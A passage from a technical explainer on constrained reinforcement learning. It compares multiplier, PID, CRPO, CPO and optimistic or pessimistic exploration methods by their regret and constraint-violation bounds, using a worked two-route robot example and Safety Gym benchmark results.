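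Any learning algorithm can use the method because only the environment changes. Sootla and colleagues applied it to three model-free algorithms and two that plan with learned models, and tested each on a pendulum swing-up task. The policies stayed within budget in every test episode, while algorithms that limited only the average went over in some. A few episodes still went over budget on tasks from OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), in which simulated robots must reach goals or press buttons without touching hazards.

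They also removed parts of the method one at a time. On a double pendulum, an agent trained with the penalty but unable to see its remaining budget became too cautious and left much of the budget unused. The same change did little harm on the simpler pendulum, because all episodes began in nearly the same position and had used about the same amount of budget by any given moment. Penalties of 10,000 or more slightly increased the number of bad episodes, which they attributed to numerical problems. A neural network therefore can't freely approach the limit of infinite n, where the guarantee is exact. The method also doesn't prevent violations during training, since the agent has to exceed its budget to learn the consequences. The larger state also gives the agent more to learn. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) extends the idea to long-run averages.

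### Alternating policy and multiplier updates

The most common attachment leaves the state alone and charges the agent for cost at a price λ, the Lagrange multiplier, which an existing optimiser can handle. Since nobody knows the right λ in advance, the algorithm adjusts it along the way. Each round has three steps:

1. Run the current policy and estimate its expected cost C.
2. Replace λ by λ + K_I · (C − d), or by zero if that is negative, where K_I is a step size.
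3. Improve the policy a little for reward minus λ times cost, and start again.

The multiplier rises while the agent is over budget and falls while it is under. For the two-route robot, the multiplier and the policy do not both settle at their optimal values.

The robot takes the fast route with probability p, so its reward is 4 + 6p and its cost 3p. Each unit of p is worth 6 − 3λ after charges. Let the policy step add (6 − 3λ)/18 to p, and let the multiplier step add 2(3p − 1) to λ. The correct values are p = 1/3 and λ = 2. Start with the correct policy and a multiplier of 1, which is too low:

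| Round | p | Cost | Reward | λ after the round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1.5 | 7 | 2 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1.5 | 7 | 3 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| 4 | 1/6 | 0.5 | 5 | 2 |
| 5 | 1/6 | 0.5 | 5 | 1 |
| 6 | 1/3 | 1 | 6 | 1 |

After round 6 everything is back where it started, and the cycle repeats forever. After round 1 the multiplier has reached 2, the correct value, but the robot is still over the cost limit, so the multiplier keeps rising. It stops only when cost is back at the limit, and by then it is at 3, which pushes the policy too far the other way. The multiplier is in effect a running total of past violations, so it keeps growing until the violation ends.

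*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) describes the same behaviour in control engineering terms. A controller that responds to the accumulated error is an *integral* controller, and a poorly tuned one makes the system oscillate, with the control a quarter of a cycle behind the error. The paper builds on a 1988 analysis by Platt and Barr, who showed that this kind of update behaves like a mass on a spring. The curvature of the reward and cost functions provides the damping. The robot's reward and cost are linear in p, so there is no damping.

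The same kind of problem can arise in a fixed environment, because the agent itself changes. *Constrained Policy Optimization* reports a run in which a simulated four-legged robot kept roughly to its limit until about iteration 350, when it learned to run. Cost then rose sharply, because breaking the limit suddenly brought much more reward and the multiplier took time to adjust. In simpler tasks, a very high starting multiplier of 1,000 kept costs down, but it could also cut reward substantially.

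### Controlling the multiplier with feedback

Stooke and colleagues add the two other terms of a standard PID controller (proportional, integral, derivative), the kind found in thermostats and cruise controls:

λ = K_P · (current excess) + K_I · (sum of past excesses) + K_D · (latest rise in cost),

again with zero as the minimum. The proportional term reacts to a violation at once and lets go as soon as it ends. The derivative term responds to a rise in cost before the limit is reached, and ignores falls. The integral term has to stay, because without it the multiplier would drop to zero whenever the agent met its budget exactly.

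In the robot example, keep K_I = 2 and add a proportional term with K_P = 2. In the first round p rises to 1/2 as before, but the multiplier now jumps to 3. In the second round p returns to 1/3, the excess falls to zero, and the multiplier drops to 2. Both then stay constant. I chose these gains to suit the example, and with others the swings would die out more slowly.

 

On Safety Gym's robots, the ordinary multiplier method overshot or oscillated in most tasks, and adding the proportional term removed most of the swings. Stooke and colleagues scored each run by its total violation, with no credit for periods below the limit. The proportional term improved that score in all four tasks they examined in detail, over a wide range of K_I. A large K_I alone also stopped the swings, but noise in the cost estimates then made the multiplier jump between extremes, and the robot earned less reward.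 The controller behaved better than the ordinary method but has no stronger guarantee, because they leave a rigorous analysis of it to later work. The existing convergence proofs for multiplier methods require the multiplier to change more slowly than the policy, which allows many rounds of violation before the penalty takes full effect.

### The average policy and the last one

Over the six rounds in the table, the robot's average cost is 1 and its average reward is 6, which is the constrained optimum. A robot that picks one of the six policies at random before each episode is therefore optimal in expectation, and many convergence proofs cover only this kind of random choice. Stopping after round 2 and keeping the last policy gives a cost of 1.5, and longer training does not help.

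The average is hard to use with neural networks. Averaging the weights of several networks does not average their behaviour, so the designer would have to store every network and pick one at random for each episode. Most people keep only the last network, but the theorem does not apply to it.

*Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* analyses two other methods that make the last policy converge. One adds small curved terms to the Lagrangian, which supply the missing damping but shift the solution slightly. The other uses a prediction of the next update and converges faster, at a rate that depends on the problem. Both results leave out exploration, so they do not cover an agent that still has to discover its environment. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) is among the latest work on the subject.

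Offsetting also matters in training language models. Developers often train a model on two scores, one for helpfulness and one for harm, both learned from human judgements. Safe RLHF limits the average harm score over all prompts and adjusts a multiplier during training. Prompts act as starting states, so very safe answers to some prompts can offset harmful answers to others. If scores above zero count as harmful and the average must not exceed zero, an answer scoring −3 and another scoring +2 pass together. Peng and colleagues presented Rectified Policy Optimization at NeurIPS in 2025, and Wei cites it as a link between safety theory and practice. It penalises only the positive part of each prompt's harm score, so the −3 cannot offset the +2. This seems the right choice where the harm falls on a person, as in the anaesthesia example, but it requires each harm score to be more accurate, because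 errors on single prompts no longer average out.

### Switching between reward and cost, and log barriers

*CRPO* (Xu, Liang and Lan, 2020) does not use a multiplier. In every round, it checks the estimated cost of the current policy. If the cost is at most d + η, where η is a small tolerance, the algorithm takes an ordinary step towards higher reward and adds the current policy to a list. Otherwise, it takes a step towards lower cost. At the end, it returns a policy drawn at random from the list. Because there is no running total to bring back down, the algorithm returns to pursuing reward as soon as the estimated cost is acceptable.

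For finite problems, Xu and colleagues prove that after T rounds both the loss of reward and the excess cost are at most of order 1/√T, with high probability. Every policy on the list has passed the cost check, so none exceeds the budget by more than the tolerance plus the estimation error. This cost limit holds for each policy separately, whereas the reward bound holds only on average over the list. The proof shows that either the list is long enough for ordinary convergence arguments to work, or the policies on it do at least as well on average as the best safe policy. The guarantee does not cover the policies that failed the check, though the agent ran those too.

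Using a neural network of width m adds a further error of order m^(−1/8), so halving that error requires a network 256 times as wide. Xu and colleagues tested CRPO on two small control tasks with two constraints each. It kept costs almost exactly at their limits, while a multiplier method with a tuned step size tended to be too strict or too lax.

*Log-barrier* methods keep the policy away from the limit by adding t · log(d − C) to the reward, where t is positive. As the cost C approaches the budget d, the logarithm falls towards minus infinity, which tends to keep a policy within budget if it starts there. For the two-route robot, the algorithm maximises 4 + 6p + t · log(1 − 3p). The optimal policy has a cost of 1 − t/2 and a reward of 6 − t. Setting t = 0.2 therefore creates a safety margin of 0.1 and lowers the robot's reward by 0.2.

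Stooke and colleagues list three drawbacks: the solution falls short of the optimum, the designer has to tune t, and the method typically assumes that every intermediate policy is within budget. The logarithm of a negative number is undefined, so a randomly initialised network that starts over budget has no gradient to follow, and a noisy cost estimate can cause the same failure later.

### Constrained Policy Optimization in theory and in code

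Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) was meant to keep every policy during training close to satisfying the cost limit. It extends a standard optimiser called TRPO, which restricts how far the policy may move in each update. The agent must predict the cost of a new policy using data only from its current policy πₖ. CPO predicts this cost as if the new policy would visit the same states as the current one. The prediction is good for small policy changes and gets worse as the new policy visits other states.

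Costs in this work are discounted: a cost t steps ahead counts γᵗ times as much, with γ slightly below 1, so the effective horizon is H = 1/(1 − γ). Each update chooses the policy with the best predicted reward, subject to two conditions. The predicted cost must be at most d, and the average distance between the old and new action probabilities (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) must be at most δ. *Constrained Policy Optimization* proves that the new policy then satisfies

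C(πₖ₊₁) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γ · ε · H².

Here ε is the largest change in expected cost, across all states, from choosing one action with the new policy and then returning to the old one. The horizon appears squared because small differences add up over an episode, and each can affect every later step.

The bound holds for every update that meets the two conditions, but it can be very loose. With γ = 0.99 (so H = 100), δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the permitted excess is about 140, although an agent that incurs a cost of 1 at every step only reaches a discounted total of 100. Reducing the excess to 1 with the same ε would require a δ about 20,000 times smaller. In practice ε also shrinks as the policies get closer, so δ would not need to shrink as much. The same work also gives a more cautious update that provably never exceeds the budget if the first policy is within it, but does not use it because its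 steps would be too small to be useful.

The program that people run departs further from the theorem, because solving even the bounded update exactly is too expensive for a neural network:

| What the code does | What this removes |
|---|---|
| Replaces predicted reward and cost with straight-line approximations | The assurance that the new policy's predicted cost is within budget |
| Replaces the distance between policies with a quadratic approximation | The assurance that the distance is at most δ, on which the bound depends |
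| Estimates gradients and current cost from sampled episodes | Certainty about the starting point: a policy may look within budget by luck |
| Shortens the step until the sampled estimates meet both conditions | Nothing further: it corrects the two approximations, but not the sampling error |
| Takes a step that only lowers cost when no allowed update meets the budget | The bound itself, which assumes that such an update exists |

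To compensate, the original experiments included a safety margin in most tasks, an extra cost for states from which a learned model predicted trouble. With this margin, CPO stayed close to its limits on simulated robots that ran in circles or gathered objects, and a multiplier method did so less consistently.

### What Safety Gym found

The first large comparison gave different results. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019), which introduced Safety Gym, tested CPO and two multiplier methods on 18 tasks, with a cost limit of 25 per 1,000-step episode. Achiam was also the first author of the CPO paper. The table shows averages at the end of training, scaled so that PPO, a standard optimiser that ignores cost, scores 1.

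| Algorithm | Reward | Excess over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO, no constraint | 1.09 | 1.13 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| PPO with multiplier | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| TRPO with multiplier | 0.33 | 0.02 |

CPO exceeded its limit on nearly all the tasks, which Ray and colleagues attribute to its approximation errors. The multiplier methods came close to the limit but lost most of the reward. With the four-legged robot, they earned almost no reward, and CPO exceeded the limit by slightly more than unconstrained PPO did. The comparison is limited because it left out the learned margin from the original CPO experiments, used hand-tuned settings, and had only three runs per task. Its end-of-training figures also don't show any swings during training.

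Rankings vary across later tests. Hsu, Huang and Ha (2021), in *Improving Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning using Unsupervised Action Planning*, counted failures during training on six robot tasks. CPO failed about one and a half times as often as the multiplier methods when a robot had to push a box past hazards, but about a fifth as often when a robot arm had to push a block without toppling it. Sootla and colleagues found that both CPO and a multiplier version of TRPO regularly went over budget in individual Safety Gym episodes. Newer suites such as *GUARD* (2023) build on Safety Gym and aim to test more algorithms under the same conditions.

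Even with better multiplier control, all the policy optimisers in the 2019 comparison would have to keep running into hazards to keep learning about them, because they learn only from fresh experience. Ray and colleagues therefore single out methods that reuse past experience or learn a model of the environment as particularly interesting for reducing harm during training.

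## Optimistic exploration with a constraint added

For finite problems, model-based learners have a proven guarantee for exploring an unknown environment, which most policy optimisers lack. The guarantee bounds the total reward lost during learning by a multiple of √K. The proof still holds after a cost limit is added if the learner is optimistic about cost as well as reward, but the learner can then exceed the limit while it explores.

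### The optimism proof

The standard example is UCRL2, which Jaksch, Ortner and Auer published in 2010. Before each episode, an algorithm of this kind updates its estimates and their error bars. In the version that Efroni and colleagues use, the error bar for a reward after n visits is about 1/√n. The error bar for a transition probability also depends on how much the outcome varies, so it shrinks like 1/n if a move has always led to the same place. The algorithm then searches all plausible models and all policies for the pair with the highest expected reward, and follows that policy for one episode.

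R̃ₖ(π) denotes the reward that policy π would earn in the model chosen for episode k. The proof has two steps and assumes that the error bars contain the true values in every episode, which happens with probability at least 1 − δ.

1. *The planned value is at least the true optimum.* The true environment is one of the plausible models, so the planner could have chosen it together with the best policy π⋆. It chose the pair with the highest value, so R̃ₖ(πₖ) ≥ R(π⋆).
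2. *The overestimate shrinks with data.* It follows that R(π⋆) − R(πₖ) ≤ R̃ₖ(πₖ) − R(πₖ). The right-hand side depends only on the policy the agent actually runs. It is at most the sum of the error bars along that policy's path, with the transition errors multiplied by up to H, because one wrong prediction can affect all later rewards. Running the policy adds data along that same path.

The √K comes from adding up the error bars. If the agent visits one combination of step, state and action n times, the error bars for that combination add up to 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√n, which is less than 2√n. With S states and A actions there are SAH combinations, and K episodes make HK visits. The total is largest when the agent spreads its visits evenly, and is then at most 2H√(SAK). Transition errors add factors of H and S, but the total still grows as √K.

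### Being optimistic about cost

Adding a constraint can break the first step of this proof. Suppose the robot with two routes estimates cost by its plain average, and after some bad luck this average is 3.6 bumps for the fast route instead of the true 3. To stay within its budget of 1, the robot plans to take the fast route 28% of the time and expects a reward of 5.67. The true constrained optimum is 6, so the planned value is no longer an upper bound on it. If the estimate for the slow route were also above 1, no policy would satisfy the estimated constraint.

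OptCMDP avoids this by planning with the lowest plausible cost at every step. Efroni and colleagues require that π⋆ always satisfy the plan's constraint and that the planned value of every policy be optimistic. Both follow from the error bars. In the true transition model, which is among the plausible ones, replacing each cost with its lower limit cannot raise a policy's total cost, so a policy that meets the true budget also meets it in the plan. The planner can therefore choose any safe policy, including π⋆, and possibly some unsafe ones. Its best planned value is still at least R(π⋆), and the second step of the proof still applies unchanged.

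Planning is harder than in UCRL2 because step-by-step dynamic programming no longer works. Efroni and colleagues use a linear program that chooses the policy and the transition probabilities together, with one variable for each combination of step, state, action and next state. The program has 25,000 variables for a room with 25 positions, four moves and ten steps, and it has to be solved again before every episode.

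A variant called OptCMDP-bonus plans with a single transition model, estimated from the observed averages, and accounts for all the uncertainty by adding a bonus to the reward and subtracting a discount from the cost. This reduces the number of variables to 1,000. Its bound has the same leading √K term, but the part that does not grow with K is much larger. The discounts can lower a planned total cost to about −√S · H², or −500 in this room, although real totals lie between 0 and 10. Truncating the estimates at zero would help, but Efroni and colleagues could not fit this operation into the linear program.

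### Why the executed policy breaks the limit

The agent runs its plan in the real room, where costs can be higher than the plan assumed. Suppose the robot knows everything except how many bumps the fast route causes. Its average so far equals the true value of 3, and after n fast crossings its error bar is 3/√n. It plans as if the fast route caused 3 − 3/√n bumps and uses the whole budget of 1:

| Fast crossings so far | Bumps assumed in the plan | Probability of the fast route | True expected cost | Expected reward |
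|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.67 | 2 | 8 |
| 9 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 7 |
| 36 | 2.5 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 6.4 |
| 900 | 2.9 | 0.345 | 1.03 | 6.07 |

In every episode, the robot goes over budget and earns more reward than the best safe policy, because it plans using the lowest plausible cost and then uses all the room this appears to leave. The excess over budget shrinks to 0.03 after 900 fast crossings, or about 2,500 episodes.

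The proof for the general case splits the excess into two parts. With C̃ₖ for the planned cost,

C(πₖ) − d = [C(πₖ) − C̃ₖ(πₖ)] + [C̃ₖ(πₖ) − d].

The second bracket is never positive, because the plan meets the budget. The first bracket is an estimation error for the policy the agent runs, so the argument about shrinking error bars applies to it too. This bounds the excess in each episode separately, so the bound does not rely on safe episodes offsetting unsafe ones.

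OptCMDP therefore has regret and violation both of order √K, counting only the positive terms in each. Its only assumption about safety is that some policy meets the budget. That policy can have a safety gap of zero, and the agent does not need to be given it.

### What the rate promises after 100 and 10,000 episodes

Suppose the bound on total violation were exactly √K. It would be 10 after 100 episodes and 100 after 10,000, so the bound on the average excess per episode would fall from 0.1 to 0.01. A total of 100 could come from an excess of 0.01 in every episode, or from 50 episodes in which the robot always takes the fast route, each 2 over budget, and 9,950 safe ones. The bad episodes need not come early. The total may also keep growing for as long as the agent learns, though more and more slowly.

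The actual constant is far larger than 1. In the form that Liu and colleagues use to compare algorithms, the bound on total violation is about H²√(S³AK), leaving out logarithms and numerical factors. For the room with 25 positions, this is 25,000 · √K, or 250,000 after 100 episodes and 2.5 million after 10,000. But the robot can exceed a budget of 1 by at most 9 in a ten-step episode, so its total violation can't be more than 900 after 100 episodes or 90,000 after 10,000. The bound falls below this maximum only after about 7.7 million episodes. It is a worst-case bound, and the two-route robot did much better. The theorem therefore describes how violation grows, but it is little help in predicting how much there will be in a short run.

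### How multipliers hide unsafe episodes

Efroni and colleagues also analysed two algorithms that need less computation, both of which replace the constraint with a penalty weighted by a Lagrange multiplier. OptDual-CMDP solves the penalised problem optimistically before each episode and then adjusts the multiplier. OptPrimalDual-CMDP makes only a small improvement to the current policy each episode instead of solving the problem in full. Both have √K bounds on regret and violation, but only if violation is counted so that safe episodes can offset unsafe ones. Both also require a strictly safe policy to exist.

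The update rule shows where the offsetting comes from. With a step size η and a multiplier that starts at zero, it implies that after K episodes

sum of (C̃ₖ(πₖ) − d) ≤ λ_{K+1} / η.

If the step size is of order 1/√K and the multiplier stays bounded, this sum is at most of order √K. However, the multiplier also stays bounded when large positive and negative excesses cancel.

For the two-route robot, OptDual-CMDP keeps exceeding the budget even with a perfect model. Its planner returns a deterministic policy, so the robot takes the fast route throughout about one episode in three and goes over budget by 2 each time. The total violation over K episodes is about 2K/3, though it stays small if episodes under budget are allowed to offset those over it.

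Efroni and colleagues believed that the method, not their analysis, caused this weakness, and they left open whether a multiplier method could do without offsetting. *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023) likewise attributes the weakness to the swings of these methods. Its method has √K bounds without offsetting, but Zuo and colleagues list it as needing a known safe policy, and Müller and colleagues consider it too computationally demanding.

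### Learning without offsetting

In 2024, Müller and colleagues answered the open question with an algorithm that needs little computation. It combines optimistic estimates with two damping terms, one that rewards the policy for staying random and one that pulls the multiplier towards zero. A strictly safe policy must exist, and the theorem's settings depend on the margin by which it satisfies the constraints, but the agent does not need to know the policy. Regret and violation both grow at most like K^0.93, measured without letting good episodes offset bad ones.

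The exponent comes from balancing two terms in the bound on each episode's excess, one proportional to τΛ and the other to 1/Λ. Here τ is the strength of the damping, which has to be small because damping shifts the solution away from the true optimum, and Λ is the upper limit on the multiplier. The theorem sets τ to K^(−1/7) and Λ in proportion to K^(1/14), so both terms are of order K^(−1/14). Over K episodes they add up to order K^(13/14), or about K^0.93. Halving the average excess that the theorem allows therefore takes 2¹⁴, or 16,384, times as many episodes.

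Müller and colleagues had to choose the settings for their simulations by trial and error, because the theorem's settings would have needed very many episodes to show a benefit. They also found that changing the step size of the undamped method made the swings faster or slower but no smaller.

In *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs*, Tran, Huynh and colleagues (2026) later reduced the number of episodes a damped method needs before its latest policy is within ε of both optimal and safe. For finite problems, the number fell from order ε^(−14) to order ε^(−6). At the new rate, halving the error takes 64 times as many episodes. Their method does not build a model of the environment. It also works in some problems with very many states, provided that a limited set of features describes rewards and transitions well.

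### FlexDOME and shrinking safety margins

FlexDOME, the method of Zuo and colleagues, adds a safety margin to the damped multiplier method. In episode t, it aims for a cost of d − mₜ, where the margin mₜ shrinks like t^(−1/6). Their analysis bounds the excess in that episode by

[learning error + damping error − mₜ]₊.

Both errors shrink at least as fast as the margin, up to logarithmic factors. If the margin's constant factor is large enough, the margin eventually covers both errors in every episode, and the bracket stays at zero. The total violation therefore stays nearly constant, even when safe episodes cannot offset unsafe ones. Like the theorem of Müller and colleagues, this one requires a strictly safe policy to exist, but the agent need not know it.

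FlexDOME's margins reduce reward in proportion to their size, and summing margins of t^(−1/6) over K episodes gives the regret bound of order K^(5/6). Liu and colleagues use a margin that shrinks like 1/√k, up to logarithmic factors, in their multiplier method, and have regret of order √K. Their margins only need to cover the total error over all episodes, so their violation bound lets safe episodes offset unsafe ones. FlexDOME's margin has to cover the error of each late episode separately, and the proven bound on that error shrinks more slowly.

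The table shows how much each bound grows between 100 and 10,000 episodes, ignoring logarithms and terms that do not depend on K. If the loss were the same in every episode, the total would grow by a factor of 100.

| Method | What must exist | Growth of regret bound | Growth of violation bound | Offsetting in the violation bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OptCMDP | A safe policy | 10 times | 10 times | No |
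| OptDual-CMDP | A strictly safe policy | 10 times | 10 times | Yes |
| Damped method of Müller and colleagues | A strictly safe policy | 72 times | 72 times | No |
| FlexDOME | A strictly safe policy | 46 times | Almost none | No |

A nearly constant bound can still be large, because the proof assumes the worst possible violation, H, in every episode until the margin has shrunk to half the safety gap. The number of such episodes is of order H⁹ times a further constant that depends on the size of the problem. With ten steps per episode, H⁹ alone is a billion.

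Zuo and colleagues tested FlexDOME on random problems with 20 states, five actions and five steps, using the theorem's margin multiplied by 10^(−5). The full margin would have made this test impossible. Even with its unspecified constant set to 1, it stays above 5, the highest possible total cost, for more than 270,000 episodes. With the smaller margin, FlexDOME had almost no violation, while an undamped multiplier method and an earlier damped one kept oscillating. When the limit was fixed, FlexDOME lost slightly more reward than the earlier damped method. Removing the damping brought the oscillations back. The results support combining damping with a margin, but they do not test the guarantee, which applies only to the larger margin.

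### Rewards that change between episodes

All these results assume that rewards and costs follow fixed probabilities. In problems with *adversarial losses*, the rewards may change arbitrarily from one episode to the next, as prices might. Regret then compares the agent with the single policy that would have done best over all the episodes.

This makes multiplier methods harder to analyse. *Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Algorithm for Learning Linear Mixture CMDPs with Adversarial Rewards* (2026) explains that the usual proof compares the agent with the optimal policy for the current reward. If the reward changes every episode, that policy changes too, so the proof no longer measures regret against one fixed policy. *Primal-Dual Policy Optimization for Linear CMDPs with Adversarial Losses* (2026) proves bounds of order K^(3/4) for both regret and violation in problems where features describe the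 environment. Its violation bound lets safe episodes offset unsafe ones, and it grows as the safety gap shrinks.

*Optimal Regret and Hard Violation for Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Roy and Das, 2026) lets the costs change arbitrarily too. It proves bounds of order √K on regret and on violation, where safe episodes cannot offset unsafe ones, without assuming that a strictly safe policy exists. In each episode, the algorithm performs one projection, which moves a tentative solution to the nearest permitted one, instead of solving a large optimisation problem.

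This seems to conflict with earlier results on changing constraints. *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (2026), which studies problems with a single decision per round, reports that earlier methods typically match only a fraction of the optimal reward when an adversary chooses the constraints. The results probably differ because the comparison policies do. Roy and Das build on constrained online convex optimisation, where the comparison solution usually has to satisfy the constraint in every round. A solution that only has to satisfy it on average can earn more and is harder to match.

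If only the rewards are adversarial and the agent starts with a strictly safe policy, it can avoid violations altogether. Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, start from a known policy with safety gap g and search for one with a larger gap, while staying within budget in every episode with high probability. If G is the largest gap that any policy has, their regret is of order

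√K/G + 1/(gG),

and they prove that no safe algorithm can do better, apart from logarithms and factors that depend on the size of the problem. With g = 0.01, G = 1 and 10,000 episodes, this comes to 200. Their bound for an algorithm that keeps using the first policy is of order √K/g, or 10,000.

### When square-root violation is acceptable

When the constrained learner is optimistic about cost, it keeps the √K regret bound of the original algorithm, but it is not guaranteed to be safe in every episode, since it may keep exceeding the budget by smaller and smaller amounts. In *AlwaysSafe*, Simão, Jansen and Spaan (2021) consider OptCMDP unsuitable for learning directly in the real environment, because even a small total violation may be unacceptable in safety-critical work.

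A designer who trains in a simulator can remove the remaining excess from the final policy by training with a slightly tighter budget. If the total violation over K episodes is at most B√K, a policy drawn at random from those K exceeds the budget by at most B/√K in expected cost. With B = 1 and 10,000 episodes, that is 0.01. Training with a budget of d − 0.01 therefore gives a policy that meets the true budget d, as long as some policy meets the tighter one. For the two-route robot, whose multiplier is 2, this margin lowers the reward by 0.02. The result still depends on how well the simulator matches the real room.

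Outside a simulator, the same guarantee can be enough when the designer can accept the excess cost during learning, but not where one large violation can do lasting harm, as in anaesthesia. For such cases, Simão and colleagues have an expert supply an exact model of the parts of the environment that affect cost, such as a map of the stairs for a mobile robot. Their algorithm learns only the other parts, and uses the expert's model to keep every policy within budget while it explores for reward.

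## Pessimism about cost, and the repair of the optimality proof

OptCMDP goes over budget because it plans with the lowest plausible costs. An agent that plans with the highest plausible costs stays within budget in every episode, provided the error bars contain the true values, because the true costs of its policy are then no higher than the planned ones. The agent can remain optimistic about reward, so it still has a reason to explore. However, the first step of the standard regret proof works only if the planner can choose the best safe policy π⋆, and pessimism about cost can rule that policy out.

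### The best policy may fail the safety test

The policies that meet the budget at the inflated costs form the *safe set*. When the limit binds, π⋆ uses the whole budget, so almost any inflation excludes it. The planner then chooses from fewer policies, and its planned value can fall below R(π⋆). *DOPE* (Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, 2021) identifies this as the point where the usual analysis fails. The usual proof drops the optimum minus the planned value, because without pessimism this difference is never positive. Pessimism can make it positive, so the proof has to account for it.

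The two-route robot has a budget of one bump on average. Its fast route earns 10 with three bumps, and its slow route earns 4 with none. Suppose the robot knows the rewards but adds 0.3 bumps to the predicted cost of each route. Taking the fast route with probability p then has a predicted cost of 0.3 + 3p, so the budget allows the fast route 23% of the time instead of a third. The resulting plan has an expected reward of 5.4, while the true optimum is 6. The robot's prediction of 5.4 may be accurate, but that no longer shows that the plan is close to optimal.

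Pessimism about cost can harm performance as well as the proof. Suppose the robot also has a third route that earns 5.5 with one bump. The best policy does not use it, because mixing the fast and slow routes earns 6 at the same cost. The robot knows everything except how many bumps the fast route causes. It has taken that route once, with an error bar of 3, so the highest plausible cost is six bumps. At that cost it could take the fast route one time in six, for an expected reward of 5. The third route looks better, so the robot takes it in every episode and never collects the data that would correct its estimate. The robot is always safe, but it earns 0.5 less per episode than the best policy, so its regret grows in proportion to K.

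### A bonus that makes up for the caution

The repair is to raise the planned reward wherever the planner has raised the cost. A known safe policy π₀ with gap g shows how large this bonus must be. Let e₀ and e⋆ be the amounts that the inflation adds to the predicted costs of π₀ and π⋆, with e₀ below g. If the agent follows π⋆ with probability γ and π₀ otherwise, its predicted cost is at most

γ · (d + e⋆) + (1 − γ) · (d − g + e₀).

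This equals the budget d when γ = (g − e₀)/(g − e₀ + e⋆), so the mixture with that γ is in the safe set. For the robot in the two-route room, with the slow route as π₀, γ is 0.7 and the mixture earns 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 4 = 5.4.

Now add a reward bonus of b for every unit of cost inflation. The planned value of the mixture becomes

γ · (R(π⋆) + b·e⋆) + (1 − γ) · (R(π₀) + b·e₀).

Substituting γ shows that this is at least R(π⋆) whenever

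b ≥ (R(π⋆) − R(π₀)) / g.

The planner picks the policy with the highest planned value in the safe set, so that value is at least as high as the mixture's. It is therefore at least the true optimum again, and the rest of the regret proof can continue. The agent never has to run or compute the mixture.

For the two-route robot, b must be at least (6 − 4)/1 = 2. With b = 2, an inflation of 0.3 adds a bonus of 0.6, which is exactly the missing amount. The difference in reward between π⋆ and π₀ is unknown during learning, but it is at most H, so b = H/g always works, which is 10 for the robot.

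The bonus also gets the robot off the third route, where it was stuck. The fast route's cost was inflated by 3, so with b = 2 its planned reward rises from 10 to 16. Taking the fast route one time in six, and the slow route otherwise, is now worth 6 in the plan, more than the third route's 5.5. The robot actually earns only 5 at first, but each fast crossing narrows the error bar. The robot takes no extra risk, because the bonus affects only the ranking of policies within the safe set.

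### OptPess-LP step by step

Liu and colleagues turned this argument into OptPess-LP, an algorithm for finite problems in which the agent knows a strictly safe policy π₀. Before each episode it does the following:

1. *Update the estimates.* It averages the observed transitions, rewards and costs. After n visits to a combination of step, state and action, the error bar is β = √(Z/n), where Z is the logarithm of a number that grows with the size of the problem, the number of episodes and the required confidence.
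2. *Inflate the costs.* It adds (1 + SH)β to each estimated cost. The 1 covers the error in the cost itself. The SH covers the transitions, since each of the S next-state probabilities may be off by β, and each such error can change the later cost by up to H.
3. *Test the safe policy.* If the inflated cost of π₀ is d − g/2 or more, the agent runs π₀ for this episode.
4. *Otherwise, plan.* A linear program finds the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those with an inflated cost of at most d.

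At the start, the inflation may be so large that no policy passes, not even π₀. Running π₀ adds data along its path, which shrinks the inflation until the inflated cost of π₀ leaves half the gap unused. Policies close to π₀ then pass as well, and the agent can start to look for more reward. The agent needs only an upper bound on the cost of π₀, which it can estimate by running π₀.

The linear program uses a single estimated model of the transitions, so it is about as small as that of OptCMDP-bonus.

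The optimistic reward is the estimated reward plus

(1 + SH) · (1 + 4H/g) · β.

The first factor times β is the ordinary bonus, which covers errors in the reward and the transitions. The second factor makes up for the pessimism about cost. With H = 10 and g = 1, the second factor equals 41, so the full bonus is 41 times the ordinary one.

The 4 in this factor comes from two doublings. First, an estimated cost may be too high by a full error bar before the algorithm inflates it, so the inflated cost can exceed the true cost by twice the inflation. Second, π₀ may have only half its gap left when it passes the test. If the inflated cost of π⋆ exceeds its true cost by Δ, the proof therefore guarantees only that π⋆ gets a weight of at least g/(g + 2Δ) in the mixture. For the robot with Δ = 0.3, this bound is 0.625, while the true weight is 0.7. The proof also leaves out any reward π₀ earns.

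All this caution makes the bonus much larger than necessary. If the two-route robot's cost inflation is 0.3, its reward bonus is 41 × 0.3 = 12.3, though 0.6 would do. The plan is then worth 17.7, in a room where an episode cannot earn more than 10. The second step of the regret proof adds up these overestimates, and the result is a regret of order

(H³/g) · √(S³AK),

plus terms that do not grow with K. This is H/g times the bound for OptCMDP, or ten times with H = 10 and g = 1, and a hundred times with g = 0.1. In exchange, the expected cost stays within budget in every episode with high probability.

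The time spent on π₀ also adds to the regret. Liu and colleagues bound it by order H⁴S³A/g² episodes when g is at most 1. With g = 1, that comes to 625 million episodes in the room with 25 positions, four moves and ten steps. This is a worst-case bound, but here it is about right even in an easy case. Suppose the slow route always passes the same ten spots without a bump. After n crossings its inflated cost is 10 × 251 × √(Z/n), which falls below 0.5 only once n exceeds 25 million times Z. In a run of a billion episodes with δ = 0.05, Z is about 37, so the robot would hug the wall for more than 900 million of them.

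### When nobody can name a safe policy

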